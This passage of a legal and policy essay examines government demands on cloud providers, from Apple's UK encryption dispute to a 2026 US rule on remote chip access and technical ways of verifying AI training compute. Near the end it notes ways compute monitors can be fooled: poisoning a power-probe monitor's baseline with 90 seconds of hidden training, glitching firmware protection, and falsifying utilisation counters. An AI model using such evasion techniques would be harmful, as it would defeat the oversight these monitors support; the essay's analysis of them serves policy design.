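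Apple is the first company known to have received such a notice. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud data such as backups, photos and notes with keys that Apple doesn't hold. On February 7, 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Secretary had ordered Apple in January to make encrypted material accessible. According to Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the newspaper expected Apple to withdraw the setting in Britain but thought this would not satisfy the demand for access in other countries.

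Apple withdrew the setting for new British users later that month and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains that without the setting, Apple keeps the keys to these kinds of data and can answer valid legal requests. Its customers in Britain therefore lost protection before Apple had built anything and before any court had decided whether the notice was lawful.

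The government would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed, so the tribunal planned to decide the legal questions on "assumed facts", which are described in Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. Under these facts, the notice would require Apple to maintain the ability to disclose data from its cloud backup service, and to remove encryption "where practicable". It would apply to iCloud users worldwide, not only to those who had chosen the stronger setting. Before using the access, officials would need a warrant aimed at particular people, organisations or places, or at a single investigation.

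A targeted warrant limits whose data officials may read, but Apple has to change the security of other customers too, because it can't know in advance which customers will become suspects.

The United States objected on behalf of its citizens. On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* then reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* says the new order covered only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of the change in circumstances, and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

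In the latest ruling, on November 19, 2026, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice, rejecting her argument that even confirming it would damage national security. According to Stanciuc's *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026), they found that officials had already given newspapers authorised briefings about it. Keenan and Basri say this is the first time a court or tribunal has publicly confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes. The notice's detailed contents remain secret. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) stresses that the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

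Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* sets out Apple's five grounds of challenge. Apple argues that the power doesn't extend to intercepting communications outside the UK, and that ministers can't use it to dictate which security features a company offers. It also complains of inadequate consultation, disproportionate interference with human rights, and discrimination compared with other technology companies.

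Apple's argument about security features matters most for cloud computing. If Apple wins on that ground, a UK notice probably couldn't force a provider to withdraw or redesign confidential computing. If it loses, the Home Secretary could make similar demands of cloud providers, and their customers might not find out. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes a broader parallel claim, in which the group, Liberty and two individuals dispute the lawfulness, necessity and secrecy of the whole system of notices.

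### Podchasov v. Russia

Apple's human-rights argument will probably draw on *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a decision of the European Court of Human Rights. In 2017, Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide the information needed to decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. The six had used Telegram's "secret chats", whose keys are stored only on the users' devices. Telegram refused, saying it couldn't give access to these without weakening encryption for everyone. A Russian court fined the company, and another ordered internet providers to block it.

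Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained that Russian law violated his right to respect for private life and correspondence. The law required internet companies to keep the content of all messages for up to six months and gave the security services access without adequate safeguards. The Court ruled for him on all these points. It accepted that an encryption backdoor built to reach a few suspects could expose everyone who used the service, and that criminals could exploit it. It also noted that investigators had other methods, such as exploiting flaws in a suspect's own device. It concluded that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked making companies weaken encryption for all their users.

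In *Podchasov*, the Court measured the burden by the harm to users rather than by the engineers' time. This makes it a better precedent than the American cases for anyone opposing access to confidential computing, because the risk to other customers doesn't depend on how much the access costs to build.

The UK is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and its courts must take the ruling into account, though they don't have to follow it in every case. The government could argue that UK notices have safeguards that Russia's system lacked, including approval by a Judicial Commissioner and targeted warrants. Those safeguards address the complaint about unchecked surveillance but not the finding on encryption, because a weakness in iCloud would exist whether or not officials had a warrant.

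The ruling would give less certain protection to the Lisbon company, which stores chemical data rather than private messages. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), the same Court accepted that companies have privacy rights in the data on their servers, but it allowed Norwegian tax inspectors to demand a copy of a server that several companies shared. But that demand covered one server and did not require anyone to weaken the security of others.

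## Providers designed to see little

Encryption is only one reason a cloud provider may know little about its customers. Even if the Lisbon company left its files unencrypted, the provider's staff wouldn't normally read them. The largest cloud companies restrict what their own employees can open, and they promise customers in writing not to access their content. A minimal-access provider is one that has designed its technology and contracts to avoid seeing customer content. Lu argues that a reporting duty is more likely to be too burdensome for this kind of provider.

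### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise

All three companies share responsibility for security with their customers. The provider protects the machines and the software that runs them, and the customer protects its own data and applications. Google calls its version "shared fate" because it also gives customers secure default settings.

| Provider | Limits on staff | Policy on customer content |
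|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Staff have no direct access to machines on its confidential computing system | Uses content only with the customer's consent; discloses it only to comply with the law or a binding government order |
| Microsoft | Staff have no access by default | Responds only to valid legal process; gives no government its encryption keys or a backdoor |
| Google | Its security measures, which include encryption, apply to staff too | May process data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services |

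Microsoft and Google also offer tools that let a customer approve or refuse an engineer's request to open its data during a repair.

Lu finds Google's terms less explicit than Amazon's and Microsoft's. Google might be able to use the word "monitor" to argue that studying a customer's workload is part of running the service. Amazon and Microsoft would have a harder time arguing this about customer content, though none of the three promises to ignore usage data.

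In 2023, Amazon added a promise to its service terms that its staff have no technical means of reading customers' content on its newer servers. Unlike most privacy promises, this one concerns what the company is able to do, so Amazon would break it by building a way to read that content, even if nobody ever used it.

### Unable to look or unwilling to

Suppose the government orders a provider to find out whether the Lisbon company's training data includes examples of hacking. An employee can open the files the same day if the provider holds the encryption keys and has only promised not to look. But if the company holds the keys, the provider can't read the files and would need to redesign its service before it could answer the same question about future customers.

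A promise is also a weaker legal obstacle than it appears. Amazon's terms let it disclose content when the law requires, so it could probably obey a valid reporting rule without breaching its contract. Microsoft's policy refers to legal process, such as subpoenas and court orders, so the company might have to reword it before filing regular reports about content, but it could do so. Lu writes that the companies' assurances would "ring hollow" if they had to build backdoors. That fairly describes how customers would feel, but those who read the terms already knew that the law could override some of these promises.

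Rewriting the terms could weaken customers' rights. If a customer consents to a search, officials don't need a warrant, and courts disagree about whether accepting a provider's terms counts as consent. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a user had consented to Microsoft's search of his online folders because the company's terms allowed it to open and disclose files to enforce its rules. The Sixth Circuit had held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that an email company's right to open messages did not end its customers' privacy in them. In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a New York court held that a passing mention of law enforcement in the terms was not enough for consent, but that terms making clear the company would actively help the police were.

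According to Lu, none of the three big providers tells customers in its terms that it will monitor their content for the police. The Lisbon company could therefore argue that it never agreed to a search. A rule requiring providers to announce such monitoring would weaken that argument for new customers, even if no provider ever opened a file.

### What Microsoft learned without opening files

Microsoft has tested how much a provider can learn while keeping its promise not to look at customers' data. In August 2025, the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Leaked documents indicated that Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. A review that Microsoft announced in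 May had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new report. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the investigators had studied the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened the customer's content. The records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit in the ministry.

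The case supports Lu's view that existing records can be useful to a regulator. Microsoft found enough in them to act against a powerful customer without breaking its privacy promise. But a bill for thousands of terabytes doesn't show whether the files are phone calls or satellite pictures. The claim about phone calls came from journalists' sources, and Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian* had drawn on information Microsoft couldn't access because of its commitments to customers. Microsoft's records were useful for checking a suspicion that somebody else had raised. Commerce might find the same with reports of chip-hours, which would show which customers to ask about but not what they had trained.

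The work also went well beyond routine disclosure. Lawyers spent about six weeks on a single customer, partly because emails and internal documents take much longer to search than invoices. A duty to report "anything in your records" about a customer's purpose would be expensive even though it would require no new technology.

### Why the same rule could cost one provider more

Lu makes the minimal-access argument in a single clause without citing a case, so its steps need filling in. Suppose two hypothetical providers are both ordered to report whether customers are training models on examples of hacking. The first runs ordinary machines and holds its customers' keys, but it would have to hire people to look. The second rents out only machines with confidential computing, and its customers pay extra because it can't see their data.

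Although the rule is worded the same for both companies, only the second would have to become a different kind of business. It would have to replace its product and withdraw a claim it had truthfully advertised, and customers who chose it for that claim might leave.

That argument about economic harm is sound, but most of the harm is hard to fit into the US legal tests. Under free-speech law, the withdrawn advertisement matters more than the departing customers. It isn't clear that the paperwork rules count lost sales as a burden. European law fits the argument better because it protects a company's freedom to conduct its business.

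The argument also doesn't support a provider's objection to reporting chip counts and hours. Both imaginary providers meter their machines and send invoices, so the report would take them about the same amount of work. Minimal access is therefore an argument against duties to inspect, classify or judge, but a weak argument against routine disclosure.

### Whether companies could design their way out

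If a provider's burden depends on how it designed its own systems, it can reduce its legal duties by choosing to know less. Providers might then compete to know less about their customers, and customers with something to hide would pick the provider that knows the least. The Justice Department made a version of this objection in the 2016 iPhone case, arguing that any burden on Apple resulted from Apple's own decision to sell phones that investigators couldn't search even with a warrant.

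Banking offers some support for the objection. US banks have had to verify the identity of new customers since 2003. A bank could hardly have avoided that duty by arguing that it had built its business on anonymous accounts, because such rules are meant to change how some companies operate.

One reply is that the loophole is smaller than it looks, because even a provider that never sees a model's weights has a commercial record of renting 10,000 chips to a customer. Another is that the government can still impose a heavier burden if it has a better justification, and evidence that dangerous developers were gathering at one provider might be enough. Congress can also accept the loophole, as it accepted a similar one when its wiretap law excused carriers from decrypting communications if they don't hold the key.

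A provider that limited what it could see before anyone proposed a reporting rule was probably responding to customers, while one that did so afterwards may have been trying to avoid the rule. Amazon described its no-operator-access system in August 2021 and began encrypting new files automatically in January 2023, both before Biden's order on training reports. Trump's order came earlier, but it concerned customers' identities, which these designs don't hide.

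The distinction is useful but hard to apply as a strict cut-off. Cloud companies replace hardware every few years, so a court would have to decide whether a 2021 design extended to a 2027 chip counted as old or new. A cut-off would also favour Amazon over a start-up that offered the same protection a year too late. And a company may have an honest reason for a late change, such as a hospital's demand for confidential computing before it will sign a contract.

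The date of a provider's change works better as evidence of motive. A court should be suspicious if a provider recorded how heavily its customers' chips were used until Commerce proposed a reporting duty, then deleted the records and stopped keeping them. It should be more sympathetic, regardless of the date, to a provider that introduced encryption because banks were asking for it and kept its billing records as before.

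US law already draws this kind of distinction. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court explained that a company is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A provider that encrypts every customer's memory for general security reasons doesn't meet this test, but one that advises a particular customer to switch on encryption because the customer's project sounds reportable probably does.

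### India's logging rules

India gave no credit for older designs. On April 28, 2022, CERT-In, the government's computer-emergency agency, ordered data centres, cloud companies, firms that rent out virtual servers and virtual private network (VPN) companies to keep records about their customers. A VPN hides a person's internet address by routing traffic through the company's own servers. The required records included:

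- the customer's verified name, address and contact numbers
- the dates of the service and the IP addresses the customer used
- the customer's purpose in hiring the service
- the ownership pattern of the customer

Companies had to keep these records for at least five years after the customer left. A separate provision required them to keep system logs for 180 days. CERT-In argued that it often lacked the information it needed to investigate attacks.

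Much of this resembled the account data that cloud companies ordinarily keep, although few would have recorded a customer's purpose in using the service. But collecting it conflicted with the way some VPN companies had designed their products. ExpressVPN had designed its servers to run entirely in temporary memory so that they couldn't keep logs of users' activity. It announced on June 2 that it would remove its Indian servers. Surfshark and NordVPN made similar announcements the same month, and Proton VPN followed in September, shortly before the extended deadline for verifying customers' details.

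The companies that left India kept serving their users there. ExpressVPN offered them Indian IP addresses from servers in Singapore and the United Kingdom. CERT-In got no logs from these companies, and their servers were no longer within its reach. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister responsible, had said that companies unwilling to follow the rules would have to leave.

The episode is good evidence that one record-keeping rule can be routine for some companies and intolerable for others. It also complicates the idea of "existing records", because one company may have always kept a record that another has deliberately avoided creating. Under the US paperwork rules, an agency could call a practice usual and customary because most of an industry follows it, which would understate the burden on a company that has never followed it.

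The VPN companies' response to the Indian rules is weaker evidence of how cloud companies would behave. A VPN company can rent a few servers in Singapore within days, but a provider that has spent billions of dollars on data centres can't move them. The Indian rules also applied to Amazon, which opened a second group of data centres in India in November 2022. A cloud company's customers can move more easily than it can, and a developer that wanted to avoid a reporting duty might rent its chips in another country.

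### The US rule that follows the chips

On November 19, 2026, the United States introduced a rule that is harder to escape by moving servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates what happens to American-controlled chips after they leave the country. Many Chinese companies had been using data centres in Malaysia and other nearby countries to rent chips they couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as preventing companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

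The licensing rule includes some reporting duties but doesn't order anyone to inspect customer content. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

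TPP is a measure of a chip's speed:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 of these chips, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, exceed the threshold. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits, but its TPP stays the same because each operation counts for half as much. TPP therefore avoids the number-format problem that affects estimates of training compute.

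The threshold is low. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in Biden's order, but only about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek's V3. If the Lisbon company's 1,000 chips were H100s, they would total 15.8 million TPP.

The company's rental would fall outside the rule even if a Chinese firm owned the company, because the chips are in an American data centre and nobody has exported them. If the company rented the same chips in Spain, the rule could apply. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. Dividing a customer's chips among several sites doesn't avoid the rule either, because the threshold covers linked data centres that operate as one.

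A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, because the Bureau of Industry and Security treats that change as a new transfer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one.

#### Ownership checks and the cost of not knowing

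A chip seller should obtain information about how the data centre it supplies checks its own customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the seller should keep records of those checks. The checks are meant to catch companies that reorganise or spin off a subsidiary to hide a Chinese parent.

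If the data centre refuses or is "unable" to supply enough information, the seller is presumed to have "knowledge" of a prohibited use. The seller must then either resolve the doubt before shipping, for example by getting better answers, or obtain a licence. Shipping without doing either could be a violation.

The November rule reverses Lu's argument. Inability counts against the data centre, because a seller that can't rule out a prohibited customer may refuse to supply the data centre. The presumption also applies equally to a data centre that has always kept few records and one that recently stopped keeping them.

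The rule affects encrypted services less than the word "unable" suggests, because the listed checks concern who owns the customer. The operator of a data centre in Spain could encrypt everything the Lisbon company does and still know who its shareholders are. An operator that took anonymous payments in cryptocurrency would be in much more trouble under the rule. The rule penalises providers far more clearly for not knowing who their customers are than for not seeing their data. That seems a sensible place to start, since a provider can verify who owns its customers without redesigning its machines.

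#### Clauses that depend on purpose

To apply some clauses, a provider must know more than a customer's name and shareholders. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control extends to a customer from an unlisted country that trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to it. The Lisbon company could have only Portuguese shareholders and still bring its Spanish data centre within the rule by training a model for a client in Shanghai.

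The rule also exempts chips that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The customer must design and use the system exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things to users. A system that generates new text, images or software doesn't qualify, so a shop that used the same chips to write product descriptions would lose the exemption.

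| What someone must establish | Where a minimal-access data centre could get it |
|---|---|
| The customer can use more than 12,000,000 TPP | Its own records of chips assigned |
| A company in a listed country owns or controls the customer | The customer's answers, checked against company registers and other documents |
| The customer is training models for a company in a listed country | Mostly from the customer |
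| The chips run only a recommender system | Mostly from the customer |

The data centre can't confirm the last two from its billing records. A training classifier wouldn't confirm them either, because a recommender system also needs training and its power use doesn't show who the client is. In practice, the data centre will ask the customer for a written statement. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends getting such statements, banning resale to restricted companies, and reserving the right to audit customers and suspend their service.

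The advice about audits affects minimal-access providers because a data centre operator that fears losing its chip supply may give itself the right to look inside a customer's work, even though the government hasn't ordered anyone to do so. Commercial pressure would then override a promise not to look. The provider can keep most of that promise if the audit covers only contracts and company records, but an audit that extends to code and training data removes much of the difference between it and other providers.

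#### Reports under the rule

Anyone relying on the recommender exemption has to report to the government. According to Katten, the report includes the customer's identity, the amount of TPP and the checks the supplier carried out. Katten also found a conflict in the rule, whose introduction suggests that data centres serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. That would leave the exemption with little purpose.

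The other main report concerns shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Most shipments there now need a licence, but those to recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The reports list the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An exporter would have nearly all of this in its sales records, so the reports are close to routine disclosure, apart from any work needed to trace ultimate parents.

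#### Challenging the rule

A foreign data centre would have little chance of winning with the free-speech arguments that Lu makes for American providers. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American chip seller or cloud company could still bring a claim, but it would be objecting to factual questions about ownership, which it could answer without opening anyone's files.

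A provider might do better to argue that the Bureau had no power to make parts of the rule. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Bureau advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations. The Bureau later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale therefore questions whether existing law supports the whole rule. The government can reply that it is regulating the transfer and use of chips, which the law covers, and not the rental service itself.

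Companies would find it difficult to challenge the rule simply for costing too much, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from most of the procedures and court review that apply to other agency rules. The Bureau is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the comments to challenge the threshold and the way it combines linked data centres.

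## Ways to report without seeing customer data

A regulator may be able to learn something about a customer's work without anyone at the cloud company looking at it. Lu recommends that legislators limit reports to objective measures of computing use and transaction records. She also recommends technology that would let a regulator learn only whether a customer is complying. She writes that courts might find the burden on providers less significant if companies adopted this technology. She accepts that more limited information would be less useful to regulators.

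| Method | What goes in | What the regulator learns | Whom the regulator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on the chip | Counts of the chip's own activity | How much computation took place | The chip maker and whoever controls the software that reads the meter |
| Attestation | Measurements of the machine's hardware and software | Which hardware and software were running | The chip maker |
| Training record | Fingerprints of the model and data at each step | Whether the declared data and method produced the model | The maker of the recording software |
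| Zero-knowledge proof | The secret model weights and the regulator's test | The model's score on the test | The developer, to present the right model |

### Measuring computation on the chip

AI chips already measure much of their own activity. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia estimates utilisation, which a bill doesn't show, by multiplying two of these measurements: the share of time that the chip's matrix-multiplication units are busy, and its clock speed as a share of the maximum. If the units are busy half the time and the clock runs at 80 percent of its maximum, utilisation is about 40 percent.

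In controlled tests, the estimate was accurate to within about two percentage points after a correction. It matched developers' own figures less closely across 608 real training jobs, but some of those figures were wrong. In one job on 288 chips, the developer's software reported 54 percent utilisation when the chips' counters showed 26 percent. A developer could therefore unintentionally report twice the true amount of computation.

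Reading these counters doesn't slow the customer's work or require access to its code. More detailed monitoring can slow the work greatly. Rahman and Tajdari cite a profiling tool that adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to a job's running time, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours.

The utilisation estimate doesn't show the number format, so a total based on it could still be wrong by a factor of two. The estimate is also easy to falsify. Ansari considers existing counters the weakest option against a determined cheat, because chip makers designed them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware, the low-level software that runs a device.

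A meter that resists tampering would need new hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that would show signs of tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how these processors could count the computation behind a model. Each would pass its results to the next processor with a signed "receipt" showing how much computation had gone into them. Adding up the receipts from the model's random starting point onward would give the total.

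Unlike billing records, receipts could show the total computing used when a developer trains a model at several providers in turn. The receipts would move with the partly trained model, and the last provider's machines could produce the total. But every chip involved would need the extra processor. Ansari reported in April 2026 that on-chip metering had no working prototype, and cited an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years.

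### Signed statements from the hardware

Customers who use confidential computing already rely on attestation, a signed statement of what a machine is running, and a regulator could too. Nvidia offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence, in which software on each server collects measurements of the chip's configuration. The chip signs the measurements, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

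Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence as an optional service. On November 30, 2026, it made the service compulsory for foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). These companies are to use it to show US export officials which chips they have and where the chips are. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 chips, but did not explain how it would verify their locations.

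A pass shows that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but not who rented the chip or what they trained on it. The service also sends readings such as power use and temperature to Nvidia, so customers gain privacy from the government but reveal a little to the chip maker. Nvidia publishes the software's source code, so providers can at least check what it collects.

A regulator could learn more from attestation if the machine were running a program that checked the model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside protected hardware, which would keep the model and the test data secret. The regulator would receive the score and a signed statement identifying the program that produced it. This method still depends on the hardware makers, and researchers have already extracted secrets from some protected servers with cheap equipment.

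Companies don't yet offer this protection for the most widely used models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google rents out protected machines but doesn't protect customers' use of Gemini models through its own service in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no equivalent. The paper suggests the companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years by adapting existing technology. The paper concerns running finished models, not training them.

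### Proving a fact about a model

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing why. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use one to prove how well a secret model performs:

1. The auditor decides how to score the model.
2. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
3. The auditor chooses the test text, which is now too late for the developer to train on.
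4. The developer runs the model and sends the score with a proof that the committed model earned it.

Producing a proof for a model's main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. The text was only 512 tokens long, or roughly 400 words, which is much less than a test of a model's hacking ability would need.

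The proof also doesn't reveal how much computation went into the model, and a developer could cheat by committing to a weaker model than the one it trained. Proving the training itself would address this but is far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

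*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a faster method with a weaker guarantee. Software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at each training step, then repeats a random sample of steps to check them. An undeclared step will either alter the fingerprint or have to change so many weights that a repeated step is likely to expose it. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. If the same held for the Lisbon company, its 30-day job could take almost 36 days, and the company would pay for the extra chip time.

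Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't tamper with the recording software, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. The checker also needs the finished model, so this method is less private than a zero-knowledge proof. They designed it for researchers who want others to trust their results. A developer hiding a training run would not produce a record, and proofs about one model can't reveal that another exists. To discover a missing run, a regulator would need to account for all the chips' time.

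### Who would build it and pay for it

Lu is right that these methods would make reporting less intrusive. A provider wouldn't have to open customers' files or withdraw a truthful promise that it can't read them, so it would lose its best free-speech argument against the reporting duty. The government would also have less need to defend searching customers' content.

The duty could still be burdensome. Under the US paperwork rules, buying or building technology to answer an agency is a burden, however little the technology reveals. Providers could also object to a compulsory meter as a costly, permanent system, an objection that succeeded in *Scarlet Extended*. Lu's argument is stronger if chip makers include meters for their own commercial reasons, because providers would then already have the readings, and reporting them would be close to routine disclosure.

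If the law required the hardware, chip makers would design it and probably raise their prices, and providers would pass on what they could to customers. Petrie and Aarne don't estimate the cost, but they guess that an increase of 1 to 2 percent would be a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required the hardware, or 20 percent with strong support from senior decision-makers. On a $10 billion data centre, 5 percent would be $500 million. That one-time cost at a single site is nearly three times Commerce's highest estimate of what its January 2024 proposal would cost the whole industry in a year.

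Such spending would be hard to justify for a domestic reporting rule. Petrie and Aarne suggest that cloud providers could verify computing use within a country. They designed the hardware mainly for agreements between countries, where there may be no company that every government trusts.

#### Chips already in use

Nobody can add a built-in meter to a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in meters would displace older ones in the most advanced AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Until then, a developer could avoid the meter by renting older chips.

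There are several partial remedies:

- A provider could plug a monitoring device into a spare slot or replace a server's network card with one that monitors traffic. An attacker could disconnect these more easily than a built-in meter.
- The chip maker could issue new firmware. On some devices, an attacker can get around the firmware's protection by disturbing the power supply at the right moment.
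- A provider could install monitoring software. Fleet Intelligence runs on H100s, but it can't produce signed attestations for them.
- An inspector could measure power use from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that precise readings may require altering servers to fit a device for every chip.

The outside probe that Kimpson tested needs no change to the chip, but the inspector must start with a recording that contains only the permitted work. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm was enough to make the monitor miss one form of hidden training. The added training caused no false alarms that might have alerted the inspector.

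Congress has been considering similar questions in the Chip Security Act, which concerns where chips are rather than what they compute. Companies could show a chip's location through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). To limit the burden, the version that a House committee passed in March didn't require tracking hardware and accepted companies' existing security practices, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports. This is similar to Lu's preference for relying on what companies already do.

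The chip industry's trade association still called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but it isn't yet law.

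### Asking the developer instead

A developer knows the number format, data and purpose of its training without needing a meter or a proof, and it can add up its computation across every provider it uses. Several governments have therefore made developers responsible for reporting.

| | Commerce proposal, September 2024 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | US companies and individuals | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Developers of the largest models, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
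| Trigger | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a computing cluster above 10^20 operations a second with links faster than 300 gigabits a second | More than 10^25 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| What they report | Current activity and plans for the next six months, every quarter; then answers to questions about security and safety tests | That the model has reached the threshold or will reach it, within two weeks of knowing | A public report on each new model and serious safety incidents within 15 days; the larger companies also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of some risk assessments |
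| Status | Never final; the order behind it is revoked | Applies since August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 |

None of these duties requires a cloud provider to study a customer's work. Commerce's September proposal would have required some providers to report on large clusters they owned. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach the speed threshold, and Commerce expected no more than 15 companies in total to have to report.

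The Lisbon company's 2.6 × 10^24 operations fall below all three compute thresholds. Even if it had trained a much larger model, the September proposal wouldn't have applied to it, because it is a foreign company operating abroad. The January proposal would have reached it through its American provider, which is the best reason for keeping some duty on providers.

SB 53 is also a poor substitute for a training report, because it doesn't require developers to announce a run. The EU's duty comes closer. Under guidelines from July 2025, a developer can estimate its computation either with the same formula that a provider can apply to a bill or from the model's size and the amount of training data. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent, and the faulty software's error on the 288-chip job was much larger than that.

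Developer reports are easier to defend under the First Amendment than a provider's guesses about its customers, because developers describe their own operations. SB 53's risk assessments are more vulnerable to challenge than a report of total compute because, like the climate-risk reports in *Sanchez*, they require judgment.

The main weakness is that developers may not report their computation honestly, and Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check. For rented chips, billing records could provide a rough check without new hardware. Suppose a developer reports 2 × 10^25 operations, and its provider's records show 12,000 H100s rented for 100 days. Those chips could have performed about 1.03 × 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision, so the developer's figure implies utilisation of only 19 percent.

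That wouldn't prove the developer was lying, since Pedersen and colleagues found average utilisation of about 20 percent in training on a group of Nvidia's own clusters. But officials would know which developer to question without anyone opening a customer's files. The check wouldn't work for developers that own their chips, because no provider bills them.
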